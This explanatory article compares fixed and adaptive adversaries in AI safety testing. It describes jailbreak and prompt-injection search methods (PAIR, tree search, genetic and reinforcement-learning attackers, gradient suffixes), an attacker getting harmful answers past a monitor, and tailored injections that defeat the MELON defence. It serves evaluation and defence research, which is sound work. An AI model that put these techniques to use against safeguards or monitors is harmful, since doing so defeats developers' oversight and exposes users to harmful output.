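# Open-loop and closed-loop adversaries in AI safety evaluations

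## What are fixed and adaptive adversaries in a safety test?

In an adversarial safety evaluation, a person or program called the adversary tries to make an AI system do what its developer meant to prevent, and the evaluation counts how often the attempts work. A fixed adversary chooses its whole sequence of inputs before it sees any reply, while an adaptive adversary chooses each new input based on the replies so far. Many published safety scores come from fixed adversaries, but the people who attack deployed systems tend to be adaptive. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes how they "probe, rephrase, reframe, and persist across turns".

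Fixed and adaptive adversaries are also called open-loop and closed-loop, terms from control engineering. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for an hour each morning whatever the temperature of the house. A heater on a thermostat is closed-loop because the room's temperature determines whether it stays on. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI test open-loop if it submits a set list of prompts, scores the replies and stops, and closed-loop if it uses each result to decide what to try next.

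### The parts of a test

The target is the system under test, either a language model alone or a model together with its safeguards, such as a filter that screens replies. The judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether a reply counts as a failure. In each attempt, the adversary sends one input and the judge scores the reply. A session is one continuous conversation, in which the target has access to the earlier turns but not to those from previous sessions.

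Studies use very different standards to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some count any reply that isn't a refusal, some require a real attempt at an answer, and others require an answer that does what the harmful request asked for. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, give this as one reason they sometimes could not reproduce the success rates published by an attack's inventors. Their own benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, scores most replies from 0 to 2 on each of two scales, one for whether the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives usable help. A reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it still scores high on help.

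The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the adversary gets the forbidden result, and it means little unless we know whether a case is an attempt or a request. Suppose an adversary makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%, but the rate per request could be anything from 5%, if all the successes fell on the same five requests, to 50%, if each fell on a different one. The per-request rate is called ASR@k, the share of requests with at least one success within k attempts (here k is 10). The adaptivity gap is the ASR@k of an adaptive adversary minus that of a fixed one, with the same requests, k and judge. If any of these differ, the gap also reflects that difference.

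An adversary may aim to jailbreak a model, inject a prompt, sabotage work or evade oversight. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which violate the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which violate the intent of its user. Sabotage is deliberate harm that an agent does to its assigned work while appearing to cooperate, such as hiding a flaw in code. Oversight covers the means by which people keep a running system in check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines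 system monitoring as the inspection of systems while they run, and a human in the loop as a person who reviews and approves actions before the system carries them out. An agent evades oversight when it gets a harmful action past such checks.

### One request, two tests

JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests, includes one for a tutorial on making a bomb. For a fixed test of that request, the evaluator writes all the prompts in advance: the plain request, the request inside a role-play, an encoded version, and the request in a template that tells the model to ignore its rules. The evaluator sends each prompt to the target in a separate session. If the target refuses the role-play, saying it won't describe weapons even in fiction, the evaluator still sends the encoded version next, unchanged. The test ends once the judge has scored every reply.

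Maple and colleagues run a current test with a fixed adversary. They send models 264 plain requests, 24 in each of eleven categories of harm, first unaltered and then transformed with known jailbreak techniques. Each prompt gets one reply, with no memory of earlier prompts, and the test excludes attacks that adapt over several turns. Across eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), 11.08% of replies to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of replies to the transformed ones. Maple and colleagues call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. It differs from an adaptivity gap because the adversary is fixed in both conditions.

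For the adaptive test, a second language model takes over the writing of prompts. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, built an early and simple version, which they named PAIR. It is a loop of four steps:

1. The attacker model, which has the harmful goal in its instructions, writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target answers it.
3. A judge marks the prompt and reply together as 1 (a jailbreak) or 0.
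4. On a 0, the prompt, the reply and the score go back to the attacker model, which writes a new prompt.

When the target refuses the role-play, the attacker uses the text of the refusal to write the next attempt. It might keep the fiction and change the request, or drop the fiction and claim some authority instead. The loop ends at the first success or when the budget runs out.

For each request, Chao and colleagues ran 30 such loops in parallel, each at most three rounds deep, for a maximum of 90 attempts. The first prompt in each loop is written without feedback, so feedback can inform at most 60 of the 90. With that budget, PAIR succeeded on 88% of the 100 requests against Vicuna, an open model, and on 48% against GPT-4, but on only 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2. All four models date from 2023 or early 2024. The difference between the 88% and the 18.65% from MLCommons does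 not measure the effect of feedback, because Chao and colleagues count a request as a success for the attacker if any of up to 90 attempts works, while Maple and colleagues count single replies. The models and judges also differ.

In the adaptive test, the judge's verdict also steers the search and determines when it ends. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 pairs of prompt and reply. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but wrongly flagged 16% of the pairs that were not jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard, an open classifier, which wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. A wrong flag stops the search before it has found a jailbreak, while a miss leads to unnecessary further attempts and can leave a success unrecorded.

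### What an adversary can adapt to

The word "adaptive" covers three practices in the literature, and a study may involve one of them without the others.

An adversary can adapt to the known design of a defence without getting any feedback from it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls an attack adaptive if it is built after the defence is complete and uses knowledge of how the defence works. For example, an attacker might read a filter's source code, work out a phrasing that the filter cannot catch, and send that one prompt. By the thermostat criterion, this attacker is still a fixed adversary, but security researchers would call the attack adaptive. A claim that a defence survived "adaptive attacks" therefore may not mean that it was tested against an adversary that responds to feedback.

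An adversary can also adapt across attempts, each of which opens a fresh session. In PAIR, the attacker model keeps a record of earlier attempts, while the target answers every prompt without context or history. The system that Zhang and colleagues built also uses past results to choose which category of risk to probe next.

Within a single conversation, the target has a memory too. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) uses the same opening prompts for every target, then has a language model continue the conversation as a persistent adversarial user. This model has the same weights as the target, so neither side has the stronger model. The adversary can quote a half-answer from turn three back at the target in turn four, but an openly hostile message in turn two can also count against the adversary later, because the target still sees it.

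### Scripts and frozen attacks

An adversary is adaptive if a different reply from the target would have led to a different input, and fixed if not. A ten-turn dialogue scripted in advance is fixed, because turn seven is the same whether the target refused at turn six, complied, or asked what the user meant. A script with branches, where a refusal leads to one prewritten line and a partial answer to another, is crudely adaptive, even though every line was written before the session began. An adversary that works down a list and stops at the first success is fixed, because the replies affect when it stops but not what it sends.

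Frozen attacks, which are prompts saved after they worked in an adaptive search, cause more confusion. Such an attack was adaptive against the model on which the search ran, but it is fixed when sent unchanged to another model, or to the same model after an update, because the new target's replies can't alter it. Chao and colleagues replayed PAIR's successful prompts on other models in this way. Of the prompts that had jailbroken GPT-4, 71% also worked on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5, 44% on Gemini Pro and 2% on Llama-2. The GPT-3.5 figure is higher than the 51% that PAIR reached by attacking GPT-3.5 directly, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the 65% is a share of prompts that had already beaten GPT-4 and the 51% is a share of all 100 requests.

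Much of the material in fixed test sets was selected by trying it on models. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers commonly reuse collections of prompts that worked on some earlier model at the time of publication. The MLCommons team screened even its benchmark's plain requests by running candidates past twelve models. It kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two and, among these, preferred the ones that most models handled safely.

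Some of the benchmark's attacks also came from programs that query a model repeatedly to find a prompt that works on it. Such a prompt is tailored to the model used in the search, so Maple and colleagues bar those models from serving as targets. They report one exception, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which helped to generate one of the attacks and was also among the eight targets, and they warn that its resilience gap may therefore be too large. That attack supplies about one eleventh of the model's replies under attack. To bound the error, they assume that every one of those replies was unsafe. If R is the model's unsafe rate under attack, dropping them would then lower it by (1 − R)/10, to (11R − 1)/10. For an R of 0.3, the reduction is seven percentage points. Maple and colleagues kept the model in because the correction would not change its grade.

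### From image classifiers to language models

The problem with fixed tests predates chatbots. It appeared in research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. The usual attack uses the gradient to compute which small change to the pixels would raise the classifier's error most, makes that change, and repeats. Researchers proposed many defences and reported strong results. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven seemed strong because they disrupted the gradient calculation. This made the standard attack fail even though the classifier was still easy to fool.

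One of the seven defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. The strongest attack in its original paper, which assumed a small set of fixed random patterns, left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over the range of random changes, and accuracy fell to zero. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one in part. The other two of the nine were as robust as claimed, and both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images.

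*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose authors tested them with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, using existing tools, even though almost all had been tested this way. The original tests had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own tuning. The situation has not improved much since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in tests but poor at scaling to large models, and defences with mathematical guarantees as typically covering only changes too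 small for the eye to detect.

This record is mainly evidence about adaptation to a known design. The attackers also had feedback at every gradient step, so the record can't be used to separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of feedback.

Research on language models then went back to fixed prompt sets. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to a difference between images and text. For images, an algorithm that needed little computation was better than any human at finding attacks, which is rare in computer security. Researchers expected the same of text and built similar algorithms, but these were slow, computationally demanding and needed much tuning. GCG, a well-known gradient method, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, some 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Human experts routinely do better by trial and error, but large-scale human testing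 is expensive. Without an effective attack that was easy to run, researchers tested their defences with prompts from earlier papers or a generic algorithm given little computation. Nasr and colleagues consider neither sufficient. Their own tuned attacks got past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, where the majority of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

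Benchmark builders use fixed sets for another reason, to make results comparable. With a fixed set, an evaluator can compare two models on their answers to the same 264 requests. An adaptive adversary sends each model different prompts, so a difference in score may come from the models or from how well the search went. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, favour adaptive search but grant that fixed suites supply shared tasks and metrics. They object that a suite captures only the behaviours its makers knew about when they assembled it.

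## Why would seeing the replies help an attacker, and when would it not?

An attacker who commits to their inputs in advance has to guess where the target is weak. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads each reply before revising can learn where a defence works and where it fails. Whether this leads to more successful attacks depends on how much the replies reveal and how much the attacker already knew. Researchers in control theory, online algorithms and operations research studied the same question before language models existed, and most of their results also apply to language models.

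### The two adversaries, formally

The adversary has k attempts at one harmful request. It sends inputs x₁, …, xₖ, the target returns replies y₁, …, yₖ, and the judge marks each input-reply pair 1 for success or 0 for failure.

- A fixed adversary is a list (x₁, …, xₖ), complete before y₁ arrives. Its author may use anything they know about the target.
- An adaptive adversary is a rule π that computes each input from everything before it: xᵢ = π(x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁).

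ASR@k is the chance that at least one of the k pairs gets a 1. The adaptivity gap is ASR@k for the rule minus ASR@k for the list.

An adaptive adversary can ignore the replies and follow a fixed list, so the best adaptive adversary always does at least as well as the best fixed one. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) makes the same observation about ways of packing a knapsack. Choosing the list at random can't beat the best fixed list, because a random list only does as well as the average of the lists that could be drawn.

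The guarantee covers only the best adversary of each kind. A real test compares a particular attacker model with a particular set of prompts, and the attacker may do only as well as the prompts, or worse. It might misread a refusal, or keep refining an idea that can't work while the next prompt on the list uses a different one.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacker model had ten turns to get a harmful answer past a monitor. After each turn, it was told whether it had bypassed the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the model. Over 100 queries with 20 runs each, this adaptive attacker did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn would have. If the first turn works in M of N runs on a query, ten repeats have a 1 − (1 − M/N)¹⁰ chance of at least one success. The formula has to be applied to each query separately, because the average success rate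 per attempt doesn't determine the success rate per query.

### Four framings, two attempts

Suppose a target complies with a harmful request in only one of four framings: a role-play, a claim of authority, an encoded message or a translation. Each is equally likely to be the one that works, and the attacker has two attempts. A fixed adversary lists two different framings and succeeds 50% of the time.

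Now suppose that the first reply shows which pair holds the weakness: the two that change the story (role-play and authority) or the two that disguise the text (encoding and translation). The attacker opens with the role-play, and there are three possible outcomes:

- With probability 1/4, it works at once.
- With probability 1/4, it fails and the reply points to the story pair. Only the claim of authority is left, so the second attempt succeeds.
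- With probability 1/2, it fails and the reply points to the disguise pair. The attacker has to guess between encoding and translation, and is right half the time.

The total is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4, or 75%, and the adaptivity gap is 25 percentage points.

If the target refuses with the same sentence every time, both adversaries are back at 50%. The adaptive attacker learns that the role-play failed, but whoever writes a good fixed list already chooses the second entry on the assumption that the first has failed, because the second matters only in that case. The same argument works for any number of attempts. When the only feedback on a request is "no", the attacker makes each new attempt knowing only that all the earlier ones failed, so the adaptive rule reduces to a list. It no longer does if the attacker carries lessons from one request to another, because a success with encoding on the first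 request is a reason to open with encoding on the second.

And if the attacker knows beforehand that the role-play is the weak framing, one fixed attempt always succeeds, and feedback can't improve on that.

The gap also depends on the budget:

| Attempts | Best fixed adversary | Best adaptive adversary, if the first reply shows the pair | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
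| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 25 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Seeing the replies doesn't help an attacker who has one attempt, because there is no earlier reply to learn from, or one who has four, because a fixed list then covers every framing. Real attackers choose among far more than four framings, so the gap between adaptive and fixed attacks can be much larger. Suppose there are 1,024 framings, and each refusal lets the attacker rule out half of the remaining candidates. Ten refusals isolate the weak framing, so the attacker always succeeds by the eleventh attempt. A fixed list of eleven framings succeeds 1.1% of the time.

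An attacker may even use an attempt only to gain information, which control theorists call probing. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) shows how to weigh the benefits of probing against its drawbacks. Suppose the attacker in the example could open with a harmless question that cannot itself succeed. If the answer identified the weak framing exactly, the second attempt would always work, which is better than 75%. If the answer narrowed it down only to a pair, the second attempt would work half the time, and the attacker would do better to open with the role-play.

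### What has to be unknown or random

A general result in control theory is that feedback has value only if something about the system is unknown or random. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, starts with deterministic systems, where the present state and the controller's action determine the next state. A planner who knows such a system and its starting state can compute the result of any sequence of actions in advance, so observing the system along the way would add nothing. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015) state that open loop is as good as closed loop in deterministic problems. Once they add a random disturbance at each step, closed-loop control can do better.

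The slides illustrate this with a two-game chess match. In each game, timid play leads to a draw or a loss, while bold play wins less than half the time and otherwise loses. Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player* gives an example in which bold play wins 45% of games, timid play draws 90%, and a tied match goes to a tie-break that the player plays boldly. A player who plays boldly until ahead and then timidly wins the match with probability 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.2925 × 0.45, or about 54%, where 0.2925 is the chance of a tie-break. A player who must choose the style for both games before the match wins at most 42.5% of the time, either by playing boldly in both or by playing boldly in one and timidly in the other.

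The chess player knows all the probabilities from the start. Feedback still helps, because the result of the first game is random and the score carries over into the second. Similarly, a language model usually generates its words partly at random, and each reply stays in the session and affects what comes next. A lucky or unlucky reply has no effect on a separate session, so feedback can help across sessions only by revealing something lasting about the target, such as a framing it is weak against.

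Under fairly weak assumptions, *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) bounds how much closed-loop control can improve on the best open-loop plan. The bound is a non-decreasing function of the mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) between the controller's actions and the path the system takes. Applied to attacks, this suggests that an attacker gains little if its prompts hardly depend on what the target is like, either because the refusals are all alike or because the attacker can't interpret them. The result is only an upper bound, so informative replies make a gain possible but don't guarantee one.

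### An adversary that knows the algorithm

Computer scientists distinguish the same two adversaries in the study of online algorithms, which must answer each request before they see the next. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) calls an adversary oblivious if it knows the algorithm's description but writes the whole sequence of requests in advance, without seeing any of the algorithm's answers. Against a deterministic algorithm, an oblivious adversary is as powerful as an adaptive one, because it can compute every answer in advance.

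An oblivious adversary is weaker than an adaptive one against a randomised algorithm. In the paging problem, a computer keeps K pages of data in fast memory and has to discard one whenever a request comes in for a page it doesn't hold. If the rule for discarding is deterministic, an adversary can keep requesting the page just discarded, and the number of pages loaded can reach K times the minimum possible with hindsight. With a suitable random rule, that ratio falls to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, or about 5.2 for K = 100, against an oblivious adversary, which knows the rule but not which page was discarded. An adaptive adversary can find that out from the algorithm's answers. Ben-David and colleagues prove that randomisation gives no protection against the strongest adaptive adversary, which also serves its own requests with full hindsight.

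The oblivious adversary is fixed but knows the defence completely. Recent papers on AI security use different names for such an attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) calls a similar attacker "static". This attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, writes its injection before the agent's run begins, and never queries the target. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), whose defence rewrites prompts before they reach the model, uses "adaptive" for an attacker who knows the exact rewriting rule and can optimise against it. Its experiments use only fixed attacks by an adversary who does not know about the defence, and the paper claims no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule.

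In the theory, the oblivious adversary can work out what the algorithm will do from its description. Nobody can do this for a large neural network by reading its parameters, but an attacker with a copy can run it. They can search adaptively in private, for as many rounds as their resources allow, and send only the frozen attack to the real target. If that attack works, an evaluation that counts only what reaches the real target would record a success on the first attempt.

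### How large the benefit can be

The term "adaptivity gap" comes from operations research. Dean and colleagues define it as the ratio of the best adaptive policy's expected value to the best non-adaptive policy's, in the worst case over all instances of a problem. They study the problem of packing a knapsack of limited capacity when each item's exact size becomes known only once it is packed. The process ends at the first item that doesn't fit.

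In one example, a knapsack has capacity 1 and there are three items, each worth 1. Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6 with equal chance, item 2 always has size 0.8, and item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9 with equal chance. The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3. Item 1 always fits and item 2 fits half the time, so the expected value is 1.5. An adaptive packer sees the size of item 1 before choosing the next item. Packing item 2 next if item 1 was small, or item 3 if it was large, raises the expected value to 1.75.

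Dean and colleagues prove that the ratio for this problem is never more than four. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, show that it can be as high as 1.37. They also study a riskier version, in which an overflow loses everything packed so far, and show that the worst-case ratio there is between 2 and 8.47. Checking just once how full the knapsack is can improve on the best fixed plan by a factor of up to 1.69. So a little feedback can help a lot, which matters for attacks like PAIR that get only a few rounds.

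For other problems, the ratio has no constant limit. In stochastic set packing, it can grow with the square root of the number of separate capacity limits, according to the abstract of a talk on Microsoft's website about joint work with Dean and Goemans. None of these figures applies directly to jailbreaks, but the benefit of adapting depends so heavily on the structure of the problem that a single correction factor is unlikely to convert scores from fixed attacks into scores from adaptive ones.

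### Predictions for safety tests

Seeing the replies should help an attacker most when the target is unfamiliar and its refusals are informative. An example is a newly released model behind an undisclosed filter, especially if the model identifies which part of a request led to the refusal or answers the rest. Seeing the replies should help less if every refusal is the same standard message, although honest users would then lose the explanation too.

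The advantage of seeing replies should also be smaller when the attacker can rehearse on a copy of the target, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Rehearsal helps more the more closely the copy matches the target, and attacks written in advance often transfer poorly between different models. Even with a perfect copy, seeing the replies should still help in long conversations, because the attacker can't predict which of several possible replies the target will give.

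The gap between adaptive and fixed attacks should be small for both very weak and very strong targets. If a fixed set of prompts already succeeds on 95% of requests, an adaptive adversary can add at most five percentage points. If none of the prompts the adversary could find would work, seeing the replies doesn't help.

All of this assumes the best possible fixed list, but real prompt sets may be far from it. In the four-framings example, a list of two rewordings of the role-play would succeed only 25% of the time. The measured gap would be 50 percentage points instead of 25, and half of it would be due to the poor list.

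## How do adaptive attackers search?

In practice, the rule that turns earlier replies into the next input is a search procedure, and another language model usually does the writing. Nasr and colleagues describe most of these procedures as one loop with four steps:

1. Propose: the attacker writes one or more candidate inputs, based on the goal and whatever it has kept from earlier rounds.
2. Score: the candidates go to the target, and a scorer turns each response into a verdict, a number or a written comment.
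3. Select: the procedure keeps the most promising candidates and drops the rest, without contacting the target.
4. Update: the surviving candidates go back to the attacker with their scores and often the target's replies, or the procedure changes the attacker itself.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access an attacker may have: seeing only the target's text, also seeing the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, or seeing everything inside the model, including its parameters and gradients. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot normally sees only the text.

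### Rewriting one prompt

PAIR, the method from the bomb-tutorial example, needs only text. It has no real selection step, because the attacker model continues from the full record of its own stream, including bad attempts. With each new prompt, the attacker writes a short assessment of what to improve. When Chao and colleagues removed this assessment, success against Vicuna fell by six percentage points.

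Chao and colleagues split their budget of 90 queries into many short streams because long ones did not help much. Most successes came on the first or second query of a stream, and in streams of more than 50 rounds the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a test of three Anthropic models, used eight streams of up to twelve rounds. Feedback can inform 88 of its maximum of 96 queries, compared with 60 of Chao and colleagues' 90.

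### Growing a tree of prompts

A PAIR stream that starts with a bad idea may spend all its rounds on it. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which has three settings. The branching factor is how many new versions of each surviving prompt the attacker writes, the width is the maximum number of prompts that survive a round, and the depth is the number of rounds.

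In each round, the attacker writes new versions of its prompts, and an evaluator model discards those that have drifted from the goal. If the goal is to learn how to cut down a stop sign, for example, a prompt about repairing a fallen one is useless even if the target answers it. The remaining prompts go to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search. Otherwise, the search keeps the highest-scoring prompts, each with the record of prompts, replies and scores along its branch. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as beam search, a standard way to explore many options while keeping only a few.

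PAIR is a special case of Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), with a branching factor of one and no pruning. Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP against GPT-4 Turbo with branching and the off-topic filter removed one at a time. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times to make up for using fewer queries. Removing only the filter lowered success to 72% and raised the average number of queries from 22.5 to 55.4.

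### How many queries are in one attempt?

Franco ran TAP with a depth of 3, a width of 4 and a branching factor of 3. If the filter discards nothing and no prompt succeeds early, the search goes as follows:

| Round | Prompts to expand | Queries to the target | Prompts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the original request) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | search ends |

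The total is 24 queries. Franco counts the whole search as one attempt, so the 7,826 TAP attempts against each model could involve up to 187,824 queries. In the same study, an attempt with a fixed template, such as an encoding, is a single prompt. Comparing the success rates "per attempt" therefore means comparing up to 24 queries with one.

Even 24 may be too low, because HackAgent, the tool Franco used, runs four streams by default. If Franco kept that setting, the maximum would be 96 queries. HackAgent's *Attack Techniques* describes the streams as independent parallel searches that all stop once any branch succeeds. The recommended settings for a thorough audit are a depth of 5, a width of 10, a branching factor of 4 and six streams, which allow up to 840 queries.

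Mehrotra and colleagues used a depth and width of 10 and a branching factor of 4, which allows up to 340 queries. garak, a program that scans models for vulnerabilities, has the same defaults. Microsoft's *Tree of Attacks with Pruning (Multi-Turn)* starts with several branches instead of one, so the same settings can give a different maximum. A result for "TAP" is hard to interpret without the settings and the number of starting branches.

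Searches often use far fewer queries than the maximum. Mehrotra and colleagues' searches could use up to 340 queries, but averaged 28.8 against GPT-4 and 116.2 against Claude 3 Opus. Early successes explain much of this difference. In Franco's study, the first round of TAP produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. As Mehrotra and colleagues define TAP, the attacker writes the whole first round before it sees any reply, so first-round successes don't depend on feedback from the target.

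A search's success rate also depends on which prompts are counted. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports two success rates for TAP. One counts a search as successful if any prompt in the tree got full marks from the outcome judge, which makes it an ASR@k. The other counts only the prompt that the search returned at the end. The two can differ because the score that steers the search may not match the outcome judge's score. The paper also replaced TAP's usual steering score with one based on a limited exploration of how the target might continue its reply. TAP found jailbreaks at similar rates with the new score, so the tree search doesn't depend on one scorer.

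### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm maintains a population of candidates, makes altered copies of some, and keeps the best. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) credits Lapid and colleagues with an early jailbreaking version that needed no access to the model's internals. In newer versions, a language model proposes the alterations.

Nasr and colleagues built a search program to attack defences against prompt injection. In each round, the program picks past attempts from a database, some strong and some random, and gives them to the attacker model with their scores and the target's outputs. The attacker model returns eight new candidates. The database sorts past attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best of each kind, so the search doesn't narrow too early to one idea. The attacker model can combine lessons from unrelated attempts, whereas a TAP attacker gets only the history of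 its own branch.

Nasr and colleagues put the most thought into the scorer. They found that if the algorithm receives only a verdict of success or failure, it can't measure progress and the search becomes random guessing. This is the practical counterpart of the earlier result that an attacker who only ever gets "no" for an answer can do no better than a fixed list. So they gave the attacker the target's written output and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate critic model. The budget was 800 queries per scenario, but most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

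### Training the attacker

The methods described so far leave the attacker model unchanged and store the search's findings as text. Reinforcement learning instead updates the attacker's weights, making it more likely to produce the kinds of prompts that scored well. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacker has five rounds per session and sees the target's output and a score after each. They ran 32 sessions for each goal, or 160 queries, and updated the weights across sessions. For several defences, the score depended on the probability the target assigned to the forbidden output, which requires access to more than the target's text.

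The usual training algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same goal with each other. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Attack and Defend*). If one of four attempts gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes prompts like the successful one more likely. If all four get 0, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. To avoid this, Bullwinkel and colleagues give partial credit for partly useful replies and also reward the attacker for prompts that stay on the goal and follow the intended strategy.

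One method trains the attacker on conversations in which it sees each reply before writing its next turn. An earlier method, SEMA, trains an attacker to write all its turns at once. SEMA's attacker learns from feedback during training, but it doesn't adapt its turns to the replies during a conversation.

Training also complicates query counts. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers against GPT-4.1 and then tested them on other models, so a count of queries to those models would leave out the training. Trained attackers also tend to settle on a few strategies. *TRAP* (2026) takes a more structured approach, using reinforcement learning to choose a path through a tree of strategies and a separate step to write the prompt using past experience. It sends the target at most ten prompts per goal.

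### Following the gradient

GCG, the gradient method mentioned earlier, needs access to the target's internals. It adds a suffix to the harmful request and computes a loss, which measures how unlikely the target is to open its reply with agreement. As *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) explains, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token replacements at each position that would probably reduce the loss. It tries a batch of random single replacements from the shortlist, keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and repeats. It carries only the current suffix from one step to the next and doesn't use the text of refusals.

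The attacker uses the budget of about 256,000 queries on their own copy of a model, and can then send the finished suffix to a system whose internals they can't see. To prepare for this, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, optimises one suffix over several requests and several models together, adding a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones.

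Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They used a gradient attack against only one of their twelve defences, and they generally recommend searching in text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that TAP's text-based attacks on agents generalised much better than GCG's gradient-based ones, which supports this advice.

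### Human testers

People follow the same loop, but they can carry over ideas from anything they have seen before. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to come across during its work, then watched its reasoning and tool calls as it ran, which is more than many attackers would see. However, the organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defence might be present, so participants could adapt to the agent's behaviour but not to a known design.

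Participants had no fixed individual budget. To compare them with the genetic search, Nasr and colleagues treated all participants as one attacker, which succeeded on a challenge if any participant did. That attacker had up to several hundred independent starts, while the genetic search had one. The scoring rewarded short prompts, which gave people a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded. The share of submissions that worked is therefore a poor measure of how hard a challenge was.

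### Generic and tailored attacks

Generic attacks, such as TAP or GCG with standard settings, use feedback but no knowledge of the defence. Tailored attacks also use the defence's design, which can enter the search loop at several points. Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of each defence's paper, which affects the attacks it proposes. Against filters, they gave the genetic search the filter's confidence score, which indicates how close a rejected candidate came to passing.

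Their attack on MELON, a defence against prompt injection, shows how much knowledge of a defence's design can help an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes it to an injection. Without this information, the genetic search succeeded 76% of the time, because some of its injections happened to work only in the first run. Given the paper and the implementation, it soon found injections designed to make the agent behave differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%. The search had feedback in both cases, so the 19-percentage-point difference reflects knowledge of the defence.

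The search can include the choice of attack method. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode that selects from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of transforming a prompt. The operator states a goal in ordinary language and can ask for a different attack when one falls short.

### Why attackers often lack refusal training

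An attacker model that refuses harmful requests may also refuse to write jailbreaks. If it does, the target never faces a proper attack but appears to have resisted one. Franco therefore used open-weight attacker models with their refusal behaviour removed. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker was a model without safety training.

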